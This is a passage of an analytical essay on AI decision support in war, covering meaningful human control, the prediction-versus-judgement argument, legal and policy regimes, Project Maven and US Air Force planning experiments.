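In the last case, a warning system estimates a 70 per cent chance that the neighbour will attack within a month, and the cabinet calls up the reserves. The software is further from any strike than in the other cases, but it influences a decision at the highest level of government. There is no weapon to test or target to approve, but the neighbour may treat the mobilisation as a threat however good the forecast is.

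In *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, Erskine reports to the UN Secretary-General on a research project about AI in states' decisions to use force. The project separates automated self-defence, in which a system would respond to an attack by itself, from software that informs leaders deliberating about war. So the distinction between autonomous action and advice also arises in a state's decision to go to war.

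The law on the resort to force applies here. In a brief within that submission, the lawyer Ashley Deeks lists ways AI could cause a mistaken decision: poor training, data poisoned by another state, or unintended interactions between two AI systems. Deeks thinks a state that used force because of such an error would probably have acted unlawfully, unless its mistake was honest and objectively reasonable or it had another recognised legal excuse. Deeks calls this body of law nascent.

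To show that it acted reasonably, a defence ministry would need to know something about the system it relied on. Deeks recommends contracts that give the ministry good visibility into a supplier's data, training process and known limitations. These precautions are useful, but they concern the quality of the forecast. The cabinet must still decide what a 70 per cent risk justifies, and no rule about weapons will help it do so.

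### Whether human control should extend to decision support

Lawyers and campaigners have long demanded "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, rather than a perfunctory human presence. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue that the same demand should apply to decision support. In their view, a person involved in using a weapon should catch the machine's failures, be accountable for the result and exercise moral agency. Users of decision support can always accept, revise or reject what it offers, but this does not guarantee meaningful control, because they can catch a failure only if they have time to look for it and some way to recognise it.

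In nuclear early warning, time is inherently short because a missile typically takes less than thirty minutes from launch to impact. Supporters of AI hope that faster detection will leave leaders more of those minutes, but Amoroso and colleagues doubt it. High average accuracy does not establish that a particular alarm is right. Machine-learning systems can also make mistakes that a person looking at the same data would not, and how they reach their results is hard to inspect. Somebody therefore has to check the alarm, and if the software saves four minutes but the extra checking takes six, leaders have two minutes less.

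That conclusion holds only if an AI alarm needs more checking than the alarm it replaces. This is plausible for an opaque system, but Amoroso and colleagues do not measure it, and people also had to verify alarms from older warning systems.

In ordinary targeting, superiors may themselves create the shortage of review time by counting approvals and expecting reviewers to keep up with the software. Amoroso and colleagues call this induced scarcity. Their example comes from press reports, based on unnamed sources, about Israel's target lists. They add that officers have an incentive to agree with the software, because they will be blamed if they override it and turn out to be wrong, but can blame the software if they follow it.

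Amoroso and colleagues adapt a standard that the ICRC proposed for autonomous weapons in 2021. The ICRC wanted limits on how long, how widely and on what scale such weapons operate, and a human able to intervene in time. Those limits make little sense for software that applies no force. Amoroso and colleagues instead require that users be able to assess whether the software's inferences are true, form a considered view of its recommendations, foresee the likely effects of acting on them, and filter out bad advice. They also want interfaces that slow users down at high-stakes decisions, a clear division of responsibility, and training in scepticism. They would prefer to set these requirements out in a treaty but, given the state of disarmament diplomacy, would accept national doctrine and military manuals.

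The opposing view is that a human decision leaves ordinary command responsibility intact, so no new kind of control is necessary. Commanders have always acted on reports they could not fully check, such as an informer's message or an ally's estimate, and the care they must take is already set out in law. According to Blanchard and Bruun, it is widely recognized that the law of armed conflict allows some reliance on automated tools, and states agree that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. A new doctrine that software erodes human control might also give a careless officer an excuse.

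Amoroso and colleagues consider a version of this objection, which holds that a human safeguard is redundant if a human always takes the final decision. They reply that extreme time pressure, information overload and incentives from above can make that decision a façade.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Command responsibility settles who is accountable for a wrongful strike, but it does not help an officer spot the mistake in twenty seconds without access to the evidence. On the target list, Amoroso and colleagues have the better argument. The remedy may be fairly simple, since superiors who set a quota can withdraw it.

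Orders cannot lengthen a missile's flight time, so early warning needs a different remedy. In another of the briefs Erskine collected, Benjamin Zala proposes limiting what AI-assisted warnings are used for and giving priority to tasks such as calculating evasive manoeuvres during an attack.

The extended standard is less useful for the plans and the forecast. The commander with a free afternoon and a sceptical staff could meet every part of it and still choose among three plans that ignore the neighbour. A minister cannot personally assess whether a forecast built from thousands of reports is true, but the same applies to a conventional intelligence assessment. The standard would rule out both if read strictly, while a looser reading would require competent advisers with access to the sources, which is sensible but hardly specific to AI.

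*Stop Saying "AI"* gives a more general reason for caution about applying one type of system's standards to another. Wood and colleagues argue that objections to one type of military AI do not always apply to another, and that rules written for "AI" as a whole could prove unworkable. They discuss drones that can finish an attack by themselves after losing their radio link. The main worries are whether the drone is reliable and predictable, and how likely it is to hit the wrong thing. They raise the same worries about a South Korean anti-tank missile whose image-recognition algorithm learned from more than 800,000 frames, which would make only about nine hours of film at cinema speed. Developers probably chose the frames with care, so the running time is a crude measure, but it is relevant to the missile's reliability.

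With target recommendations, Wood and colleagues worry more that people will let software decide who may be killed. A very reliable recommender could make that worse, because its users would have less reason to think. Decision support and autonomous weapons also need different remedies. Geographical limits can contain a missile that strays, but they don't constrain a forecast. Displaying the underlying evidence may help a minister, but it is no use when a drone is two seconds from impact. Wood and colleagues also separate software that processes intelligence from software that nominates targets. Both can make the same mistake, but it matters more in software that nominates targets because it can put a person on a strike list.

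Their warning does not refute the case for extended control, because Amoroso and colleagues rewrote the ICRC's standard before applying it to software. But the warning is a reason against using the same standard for a target list, a campaign plan and a war warning.

### What the rules cover

International rules and talks make the same distinction, and they are more developed for autonomous weapons than for decision support. The table is based on Blanchard and Bruun's June 2025 account and the US directive.

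| Rules or talks | Autonomous weapons | Decision support |
|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Applies | Applies when people use it to plan or carry out attacks |
| Legal review of new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions | Clearly applies | Unsettled |
| UN expert group in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons | Its main subject | Largely outside its mandate |
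| General Assembly resolution 79/239 on military AI (2024) | Within its general scope | Within its general scope |
| US-led Political Declaration on military AI and autonomy (2023), not legally binding | Within its general scope | Within its general scope |
| US directive 3000.09 | Applies | Applies only to functions of a weapon system |

The ICRC argues that states should conduct legal reviews of decision-support software if it is part of a weapon platform or influences how forces use weapons. That standard would probably cover the target list and might cover the three plans, depending on how broadly a government reads "influences". Extending it to a political forecast would be hard to justify.

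States established the Geneva group in 2016 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. The group has mostly avoided tying its work to any one technology, so it can miss problems specific to AI. States discuss military AI in general in the General Assembly's First Committee and at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which produced a "blueprint for action" in September 2024. In June 2025, no multilateral forum was dedicated to decision support.

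Blanchard and Bruun describe how states could address this. States could add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons, which would draw on a decade of expertise but would either cover only the software closest to a weapon or make the agenda unmanageable. A separate process could cover more, but it would take time and money and might conflict with the existing talks. States could also leave the subject to general discussions of military AI, which would probably produce only high-level guidance. Blanchard and Bruun recommend that states consider a separate process. That process might still leave out the cabinet's forecast if it covered only targeting, as their own comparison does.

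US policy is more detailed, but it too concentrates on weapons. Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. The Department of Defense exempts several categories, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against objects, such as incoming missiles, in very sudden or very large attacks. A Patriot in automatic mode seems to fit this category, so a weapon can be fully autonomous under the definition and still not need the special review. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

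The US Defense Department's directive requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or set a minimum time for an operator's decision. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, points out that the directive binds only the Defense Department and not the CIA, which has played an active part in US drone operations. No government-wide policy existed when the directive was issued.

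Tan still treated the 2023 definitions as current in July 2026. The Pentagon has since reorganised its work on autonomous weapons. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a command to bring military drone operations together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that a memo has since set near-term deadlines for establishing it.

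The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026 was partly about the same line. The contract terms that Anthropic refused to drop ruled out fully autonomous weapons but not decision support, for which Claude was already used in Maven. For CNAS, a more fundamental question is how people will keep control of a war fought at machine speed when they can no longer supervise everything the software does. The terms did not address that question, and would not have stopped Claude from writing the commander's three plans.

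## Prediction, judgement and the argument that humans matter more

A cabinet warned of a 70 per cent chance of attack still has to decide how bad it would be to mobilise for nothing or to be caught unprepared. Goldfarb, an economist, and Lindsay, a political scientist, build on this gap between forecasts and decisions in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), concluding that armed forces that rely more on AI will also depend more on people. They developed the argument further in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022).

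### How the argument works

In this argument, a decision has four parts. Data describe the world, prediction infers what the data leave out, judgement settles what the possible outcomes are worth, and action carries out the choice. These parts roughly match the steps of Boyd's loop. *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, a short version of the argument in The National Interest, uses the weather as an example. A program can estimate the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella also depends on how much someone minds getting wet and how much they mind carrying it.

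Machine learning has made prediction much cheaper. When something becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable, as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. Goldfarb and Lindsay think cheaper prediction makes data and judgement more valuable in the same way, because every forecast needs data and somebody to decide what to do about the result.

They see a similar pattern in military history. Industrial machines took over much of the moving and firing, and digital networks took over much of the gathering and passing on of information. Guided weapons then let smaller forces do what massed bombing had done, but using them well took larger headquarters and better-educated staff. AI is now taking over part of the interpretation, and they expect the demands on people to shift again, this time to judgement.

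Good data is scarce in war because enemies hide and lie, and because wars are too rare and too varied to provide many comparable cases. Judgement is scarce too, because governments, allies and armed services disagree about what they are fighting for and what they may do to win. If AI depends on data and judgement, people who can supply them become more valuable to an army that uses it.

The argument allows for full automation in some cases. If someone can say in advance what to do in every situation, a single act of judgement covers thousands of decisions, and authority moves up to whoever wrote the rule. When situations vary too much for that, people have to judge each one as it comes, and authority moves down to them. In medicine, some diagnoses point to one treatment, but the right treatment for diabetes or depression depends on the patient. Similarly, an army can write one rule for reordering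 spare parts, but it would struggle to write one for when to shell roads near a neutral border.

### One forecast, two decisions

A little arithmetic makes the distinction between prediction and judgement clearer. Suppose software puts the probability of an enemy attack this week at p, and the government is considering a response. Let C be the cost of responding if the alarm is false, and L the loss that the response avoids if the alarm is true. Compared with doing nothing, responding gains pL on average and costs (1 − p)C. It is worthwhile when the gain is larger than the cost, which rearranges to:

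p > C / (C + L)

The right-hand side is the threshold for action. Suppose the forecast is 60 per cent and there are two possible responses. Moving aircraft into shelters loses 1 unit if the alarm is false and gains 3 if it is true. The threshold is 1/4, or 25 per cent, so the government should move them. Striking first loses 9 if the enemy had no plan to attack, because it starts a war that would not otherwise have happened. It gains only 1 if the enemy did plan to attack, because the defences would have stopped most of the attack. The threshold is 9/10, or 90 per cent, so the government should hold back. On average, sheltering the aircraft gains 1.4 units and striking first loses 3.

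Raising the forecast from 60 to 80 per cent would change neither decision, but a different view of the stakes could. If ministers concluded that a first strike would save 7 units instead of 1, the threshold for striking would fall to 56 per cent, which the original forecast of 60 per cent exceeds.

The same formula shows why better forecasts can make judgement matter more. Suppose a mistaken strike loses 25 units, but the cabinet believes it loses 9. The threshold for striking should be 96 per cent, but the cabinet uses 90. As long as the software never reports a probability above 60 per cent, this error does no harm, because the cabinet wouldn't strike at either threshold. If a better model correctly reports 95 per cent, the cabinet strikes and loses 0.3 units on average, even though the forecast is right in 19 cases out of 20. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal,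 Gans and Goldfarb, 2016), an early draft of the underlying economics, makes the related point that better prediction lets people take riskier decisions and could make outcomes more variable.

### Which tasks suit machines

Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how much data they offer and how difficult the judgement is, with an example for each combination.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
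|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgement** | Machines have the advantage (logistics and administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work as a team (intelligence and planning) | People have the advantage (strategy and command) |

Automation is risky where the goal is clear but the data are poor, because the machine will act on mistakes as it pursues the goal. Most decision support falls in the same category as intelligence and planning, where staff have masses of reports but the mission and conditions keep changing. Somebody therefore has to notice when the data no longer fit the question.

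A task can move between these categories. Armed forces now have so much drone video that in many places they no longer lack the data to find trucks. More footage can help establish that the vehicles on the bridge are trucks, but it does not help with the judgement of how much it is worth to keep the neighbouring state out of the war.

The table also depends on how someone describes the task. A headquarters can make the judgement in targeting look clear by ordering its staff to find as many high-value targets as possible. That order is easy to automate because it leaves out the hard question of whether striking those targets serves the purpose of the war.

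### Larger staffs, busier corporals and enemies who adapt

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect headquarters to become more complex as people manage data, debug software and reconcile the views of units, agencies and allies that have to work more closely together. They also expect junior ranks to exercise more judgement. In 1999 General Charles Krulak of the US Marine Corps wrote of the "strategic corporal", a junior leader whose small decisions can have large political effects. With AI, that corporal would also have to assess whether the data behind a prediction are reliable, and reprogram the system when conditions change.

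Spreading judgement this widely has drawbacks. More people can block a decision, which may lead to paralysis or to deals that serve one service's interests, and responsibility becomes harder to assign. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, doubts that better training and recruitment would prepare junior leaders to exercise this much judgement. Under pressure to act quickly, they might alter the software without permission and work against the government's aims. Boyd himself thought that the fast rhythm of lower units had to fit within the slower rhythm of the levels above them.

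Adversaries will adapt as well. They can feed false data to an army that uses AI, adopt tactics absent from its models' training data, or present it with targets that are politically damaging to attack. They can also try to divide its allies or turn its public against the war, which would make agreement on aims harder. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore think AI could make wars longer and less decisive, although many commentators expect it to make wars faster.

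The board game Go provides a small example of such adaptation. *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (Hunter and Bowen, 2023) cites a human player's victory over a leading Go program in February 2023, seven years after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. The player used a tactic that the program handled badly. However, another program had helped to find that weakness, so the ability to change the problem is not unique to people.

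The evidence on how AI affects military staffs is mixed. Officials credit Maven with greatly reducing the number of people needed, and it has replaced several separate data systems. Neither change suggests growing complexity. But a headcount for one targeting cell may leave out the engineers and contractors who keep the platform running.

According to an early assessment of the war in Ukraine in The National Interest, AI had so far played mostly supporting roles, such as helping Western agencies sift satellite images and intercepts, and had helped to prolong the war by making Ukraine better able to resist. The assessment attributes Russia's worst intelligence failures mainly to the insularity of its leaders, and only slightly to poor data or analysis. This supports the view that prediction was not what Russia lacked most. However, it is a single case, and governments with less insular leaders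 also misjudged how the two armies would perform.

### Stable institutions and the lesson of missile defence

Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues that businesses find data and judgement easier to come by than militaries do because businesses can rely on institutions, meaning the shared rules, standards and habits that let people cooperate. A ride-hailing company can automate its routing and billing because maps follow common standards and it has records of many earlier trips. Courts enforce its contracts, and everyone agrees that the passenger wants to reach the address. War takes place largely outside such institutions, and each side tries to break those that the other relies on.

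To make this more precise, Lindsay goes through eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell proposed for tasks suited to machine learning:

- The task links well-defined inputs to well-defined outputs.
- Large digital data sets of examples exist or can be created.
- There is clear feedback on clearly defined goals.
- The task does not require long chains of reasoning that depend on background knowledge or common sense.
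- Nobody needs a detailed explanation of the decision.
- Users can tolerate some errors.
- The thing to be learned does not change quickly.
- The task needs no special physical skill.

War meets few of these conditions. Tolerance for error is the easiest to meet, since armed forces accept that some bombs will miss, but that tolerance does not extend to nuclear operations or a hostage rescue. The need for slow change is a problem for AI enthusiasts, because AI will make that condition harder to meet if it does speed up war.

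The list describes an earlier generation of machine learning. Current language models can work through long chains of reasoning and draw on wide background knowledge, so the fourth condition excludes much less than it did. The shortage of clear feedback is harder to fix, because even a better model cannot learn from the outcomes of wars that have not happened.

Lindsay expects military AI to work best where armed forces most resemble a civilian bureaucracy, as in logistics, personnel, medicine and intelligence analysis. It should also suit authoritarian governments that want to watch their own citizens, because they have surveillance data and agree on what they are looking for. Maven's spread into logistics, readiness and budgeting fits this account. Its heavy use in targeting fits less obviously, although an air campaign with standard target lists and approval chains is among the more bureaucratic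 forms of war. The theory risks becoming hard to refute, because a supporter can credit almost any success to good institutions after the fact.

An older dispute strengthens the argument. In the 1980s the Reagan administration began the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for an automated shield against ballistic missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from its panel on battle-management computing and in 1985 published his technical objections, which Lindsay revisits.

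Parnas pointed out that the software would have to tell warheads from decoys without knowing beforehand what either looked like, and that the enemy could change some of their characteristics on the day of battle. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions. Programmers usually make military software reliable by fixing it in use. They had flown to Navy ships by helicopter to do this, and had left debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such fixes. A mathematical proof that the software was correct would not have helped either, because nobody could specify exactly what it was supposed to do.

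He also criticised the organisation behind the project. People told him they knew the software could not be built but wanted to continue because the money might fund some good research. Lindsay sees a similar incentive today for contractors and military services to oversell AI and undervalue the human work it depends on.

Parnas was sceptical of the AI of his time, which relied on hand-written rules. Learned models cope better with variation, and tools for checking software have improved, but a proof still shows only that a program meets its specification. His objections also apply more to some kinds of decision support than to others. Soldiers use detection software every day, so they see many of its mistakes and can ask for repairs. Software that warns of a surprise attack is much more like missile defence, since it may face only one real test in decades, with minutes to correct an error.

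### Judgement that is already in the software

The claim that easier prediction makes human judgement more valuable depends on a fairly clear line between prediction and judgement, but developers often build judgements into the software. A developer who hides every detection with less than a 25 per cent chance of being right has in effect decided that missing a real target is three times as bad as showing a false one.

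Johnson describes another case, a digital triage assistant that a NATO command has been developing with Johns Hopkins University. It would use injury data and casualty scores to help decide which of the wounded to treat first. Estimating who will survive is a prediction, but deciding whether to treat a soldier before a more badly injured civilian is a judgement. The ranking necessarily implies an answer to that question, even if nobody deliberately chose one.

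Goldfarb and Lindsay could reply that a person still made these judgements, only earlier, and that their argument always allowed for judgement specified in advance. This is a fair reply, but it means that importance might have shifted from the officer reading the map to the contractor who set the cut-off.

Johnson thinks the line will blur further because tired people under pressure tend to hand their thinking over to machines, and governments competing with rivals will be tempted to let them. He also cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a system has power over people's thinking if it selects what they see without disclosing what it has left out.

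Peter Layton argues in RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* (2025) that decision-support tools favour what people can count, such as lost tanks and troops, over what they can't, such as the shock that makes an enemy commander give up. Armies using these tools may therefore drift towards wars of attrition without anyone choosing to. Layton suggests that this could have contributed to the more static fighting in Ukraine in 2023, but concedes that nobody can prove it. Minefields and ammunition shortages are simpler explanations. The mechanism is still plausible, and a staff could check for it by asking whether its software ever ranks a plan highly for reasons other than expected losses.

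Estimates of C and L also contain predictions, which further blurs the line between prediction and judgement. The figure of 9 for a mistaken strike combines a forecast of how other states would respond with a decision about how much their responses matter. Software can help with the forecast, but it cannot settle questions of value, such as how many soldiers a strip of territory is worth. In *The More Dismal Science*, Lindsay (2024) regards deciding what is worth killing and dying for as the highest form of judgement in national security. AI may make that judgement harder by adding to the things states compete over, such as Taiwan's chip factories.

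Software can also learn values from people's choices. Suppose a commander always took precautions when the forecast reached 30 per cent and never when it was below 20. A program could use the threshold formula to infer that the commander thinks a missed attack is between 2.3 and 4 times as bad as a false alarm, and could apply that ratio to the next warning. The program would then be predicting the commander's judgement. This may work well in familiar cases, but it also copies old mistakes and offers little guidance in a crisis where the stakes are new.

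The distinction between prediction and judgement is hardest to apply to language models. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that drafts several courses of action for a commander. Lindsay counts generated text as prediction too, which is technically right because a language model writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. But a plan produced this way can still contribute judgement to a decision. If the draft recommends cutting the enemy's supply route and accepting a moderate risk that the neighbour joins the war, it contains a proposed value judgement. Researchers already ask models to choose between restraint and force in simulated crises.

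A defender of the original argument can say that judgement remains human because the commander still has to adopt the proposal. But a commander who has that authority may not think the proposal through. If the staff has no time to question the draft, people can have less influence on a decision even as they become more important to its quality.

In the economic model behind the argument, from *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), prediction and judgement reinforce each other only as long as judgement is not too difficult. Roughly, if working out the stakes takes too much effort, people stick to a safe default whatever the forecast, and a better forecast gives them little reason to think harder. This is a problem for a theory of war, which starts from the claim that judgement in war is exceptionally difficult.

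Armed forces could test whether people matter more by giving good and poor staffs the same software. Human judgement has become more important if the gap between their results grows, and less important if the poor staffs catch up. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) wants the US military to look at how well people and machines work as a team instead of concentrating on the model's reliability, and this test would suit that approach.

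### Good plans that nobody understands

A different challenge is that machines may become better strategists than the people they advise. In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025), a War College professor and an army officer, expect advanced AI to propose excellent plans that commanders cannot understand. Commanders would have to carry them out anyway or risk losing to an enemy who follows such plans.

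Hill and Blair's historical example is the 1863 Vicksburg campaign. General Ulysses S. Grant proposed to march deep into enemy territory without a protected supply line. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman thought the plan reckless but obeyed, and the city fell. The modern example is a move by AlphaGo against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake. Hill and Blair argue that the more creative a machine's plan is, the harder people will find it to understand at first. They also argue that commanders cannot rely on the machine's own explanation.

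They propose cross-checking instead, modelled on artillery crews, who fire only when independent calculations agree. Several separately developed AI systems would work on the same problem. A plan would go to the commander if the systems agreed, and people would investigate if they disagreed.

Go is a weak guide to military strategy because its rules define what winning means, so a program can play millions of games and learn from each result. No such rules define winning in war, and whether a plan is brilliant depends on what the government wants. A plan that captures a city and brings a neighbour into the war may be brilliant for one government and disastrous for another. People cannot judge a plan without knowing what it is supposed to achieve and what it puts at risk.

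The cross-checking that Hill and Blair propose can miss errors, because models trained on much the same text may agree on the same mistake. Requiring agreement could also screen out the original plans they hope to use, since other systems are less likely to find them. Cross-checking works better for problems with a checkable answer, such as a firing solution or a fuel estimate.

Vicksburg also shows that an original plan can be hard to think of but easy to explain. Sherman understood what Grant intended but disagreed about the risk. He also knew and trusted Grant. According to an article in Military Strategy Magazine, predictions of this kind assume that language models are already suitable for military planning, which is open to question.

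Still, the challenge is serious for anyone who argues that humans should command because they are cleverer than machines. If machines become better planners, the remaining reason to keep people in charge is that they decide what the plan is for and answer for the consequences.

### Whether a machine could command

Hunter and Bowen reject machine command on logical grounds. They argue that machine learning is inductive, meaning it generalises from past cases, whereas command requires abduction, which is reasoning from incomplete and surprising evidence to the best explanation. Suppose trucks that have always crossed a bridge without lights appear one night with their headlights on. An inductive system might classify this as an unusual convoy, while a good commander would ask whether the enemy wants someone to see it. Hunter and Bowen say that more data or computing power cannot turn induction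 into abduction, and they apply this argument to tactical as well as strategic decisions.

That makes them more pessimistic than Goldfarb and Lindsay, who expect people and machines to do much planning together. They also base their pessimism on undecidability, the mathematical result that for some problems no program can give the right answer in every case. One of the works they cite shows that even the card game Magic: The Gathering is complex enough to run any computation. They argue that if no program can work out the result of every position in a card game, none will master war.

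The best reply is that how a system learned does not determine what it can do. A language model learns from past text, but when someone asks why the trucks have their headlights on, it can suggest deception, carelessness or a signal to another unit, and say which is most likely. It takes experiments, not just logic, to find out whether its suggestions are as good as a commander's. The argument from undecidability counts equally against people, who cannot solve every case of an undecidable problem either. Generals need only a good enough answer to the case in front of them. A practical worry remains that a surprising enemy move may have few useful precedents.

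Johnson shares the view that abduction gives people an advantage. He also argues that tactical decisions have strategic effects, so keeping AI out of the highest decisions while allowing it in lower-level ones will not contain its influence. This seems right, but his claim that machines cannot reliably complement people at all in understanding the strategic environment is too sweeping. An analyst who uses software to search a million images for signs of mobilisation may understand a crisis better, even though the software cannot analyse the politics.

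King (2023), in *AI At War*, argues that the important change AI brings is organisational, and is less interested in whether machines can reason. He describes AI as a form of digitised military intelligence, a new way of seeing what the enemy is doing. He observes that the managers of Google and Amazon use it to understand their markets but do not let it make their strategic decisions. In his view, technology companies ultimately sell expertise and develop software step by step around a particular problem. Armed forces therefore need partnerships with these companies, and data scientists, engineers and programmers inside their command posts.

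Project Maven worked this way at first. Companies had 90 days to show they could be useful, and the Pentagon extended their contracts only if they made progress. By July 2017 the software could detect 38 classes of object. King's description fits that period well, and it explains why buying a model is not enough to make an army good at using it.

Part of King's account is out of date. The claim that even a tiny change in the environment or the data makes machine learning useless is much too strong for today's language models. An officer can ask one a new question without waiting for a programmer to build a tool. That could reduce the need for specialists in each headquarters and concentrate expertise in the few companies that train the models. The specialists at those companies would still be human, as King expects, but they would work outside the chain of command and might never learn which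 war their choices affected.

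## What "fighting at machine speed" claims

Much of the case for putting AI into headquarters rests on speed. Officials and officers often predict wars fought at machine speed, a tempo of analysis or action set by computers and too fast for people to deliberate over each step. The phrase combines four claims:

- Analysis gets faster.
- The whole decision cycle gets faster, from the first report to the order.
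- The side with the faster cycle wins.
- Rivals therefore force each other to remove the steps that people carry out.

Someone can accept that analysis is getting faster and still doubt the other claims on the list. There is good public evidence for faster analysis, but the evidence for the other claims is much thinner.

### Where the phrase comes from

The hope of winning by deciding faster is older than military machine learning. HCSS's *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (2025), a policy note from a Dutch research institute, traces this hope from Boyd's loop to the "network-centric warfare" that US and NATO planners developed from the mid-1990s. The planners hoped that shared information and precision weapons would let them complete the loop before an enemy could respond.

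John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, a technology entrepreneur, went further in a 2017 article for the U.S. Naval Institute. They used "hyperwar" for a conflict in which people make almost none of the decisions in the loop, so each pass through it becomes nearly instantaneous. People would set broad goals, and machines would make, carry out and adapt the plans.

Allen and Husain illustrate this with two invented battles. In one, a swarm of autonomous weapons cripples an American destroyer whose crew cannot react in time. In the other, set in 2027, a ship with autonomous defences survives a similar attack, and its captain concludes that almost every step left to a person had endangered the ship. The captain still launches the defending swarm with a sweep of the hand, so even in this battle a person makes the decision to open fire.

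They extend the argument from a sea battle lasting minutes to every level of war. At the strategic level, they expect AI to give commanders a speed of command that will "consistently dominate" the enemy. The two stories don't support this, because no government has to make a decision in either.

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up, used the phrase in its 2021 final report. The *Final Report Executive Summary* calls it "an invitation to disaster" to go without AI against adversaries who operate at machine speeds. Its examples are cyber and disinformation attacks, drone swarms and missiles, most of which leave a defender very little time. The commissioners were more cautious about command in general. In *AI and Warfare*, their summary of one chapter, they expected AI to automate some steps between sensor and weapon, but wanted human-centred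 command to remain the standard for the foreseeable future.

Chinese military writers use a broader term, "intelligentised" warfare, for war fought with AI in weapons, command and planning. China's 2019 defence white paper described it as approaching. Some Chinese officers have also written of a battlefield "singularity", after which people could no longer keep up with the pace of combat. CNAS borrows the Chinese term but expects the change to take decades.

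The latest major US statement is a memorandum of 9 January from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. One heading reads "Speed Wins", but the text under it is mostly about how quickly the department learns, buys and updates software. Suppliers should be able to deploy their newest models within 30 days of public release, and a board that meets monthly can waive rules that slow adoption. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) reads the strategy as a bet that the side that learns and fields AI fastest will win. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era" and promised in the same sentence to match the pace of the AI industry, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy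 Document*.

An army could update its models every month and still take a week to approve a plan. But the memo also orders a project called Agent Network, which is meant to apply AI agents to everything from planning campaigns to firing weapons, so faster decisions in combat are part of the aim.

### How much faster analysis has become

The most quoted figure comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. With a targeting cell of roughly 20 people, the corps matched the performance of the equivalent cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history.

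Probasco relied on interviews and on watching one exercise, not on a controlled test. The 2003 cell worked in a real war, while the corps was shooting at practice targets, and at least 21 companies were helping with the software. The comparison is about staff numbers, but *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites it for a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately.

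Labour can fall much more than elapsed time. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, has said that producing a list of a thousand targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003 and one person two weeks in 2026, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw. On those figures, labour fell by a factor of roughly 650 to 1,300, but elapsed time fell by a factor of only 13. Palantir sells the software, so both results need some caution.

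Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalls in an interview that CSIS quotes that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and only 3 per cent analysing it. This is a plausible reason for large gains in speed. CSIS also cites an unnamed official who credits computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold one.

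The US Air Force has published more specific results from three experiments it ran in 2025, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which planners and software worked on the same kinds of problem. The figures below come from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) and, for the last experiment, from the Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

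| Experiment | Software | People | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | About seven times faster than people | – | No more than people made, according to the Air Force |
| DASH-2 (July) | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | Some of the software's plans would not have worked |
| DASH-3 (September) | Plans in under a minute | About 19 minutes | 97% of the best tool's plans were valid, against 48% of people's |

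In July, six company teams and one Air Force team had two weeks to build tools that matched aircraft and weapons to targets. Their software produced plans about 400 times faster than people, but it made subtle mistakes. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general who described the results gave the example of choosing an infrared-guided weapon for a day with heavy cloud. An official Department of War account nevertheless described the software as about as accurate as people.

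The September result is more impressive because the best tool was both faster and more accurate. But the comparison is between the best of seven teams' tools and typical human performance, and the Air Force does not say how many human planners took part. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme behind the experiments, adds further caveats. The American, British and Canadian planners had one hour for problems outside their normal training, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. One planner was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same background material of about 20 pages, but the company with the best tool had reformatted all of it for its software. None of the tools was ready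 for operational use.

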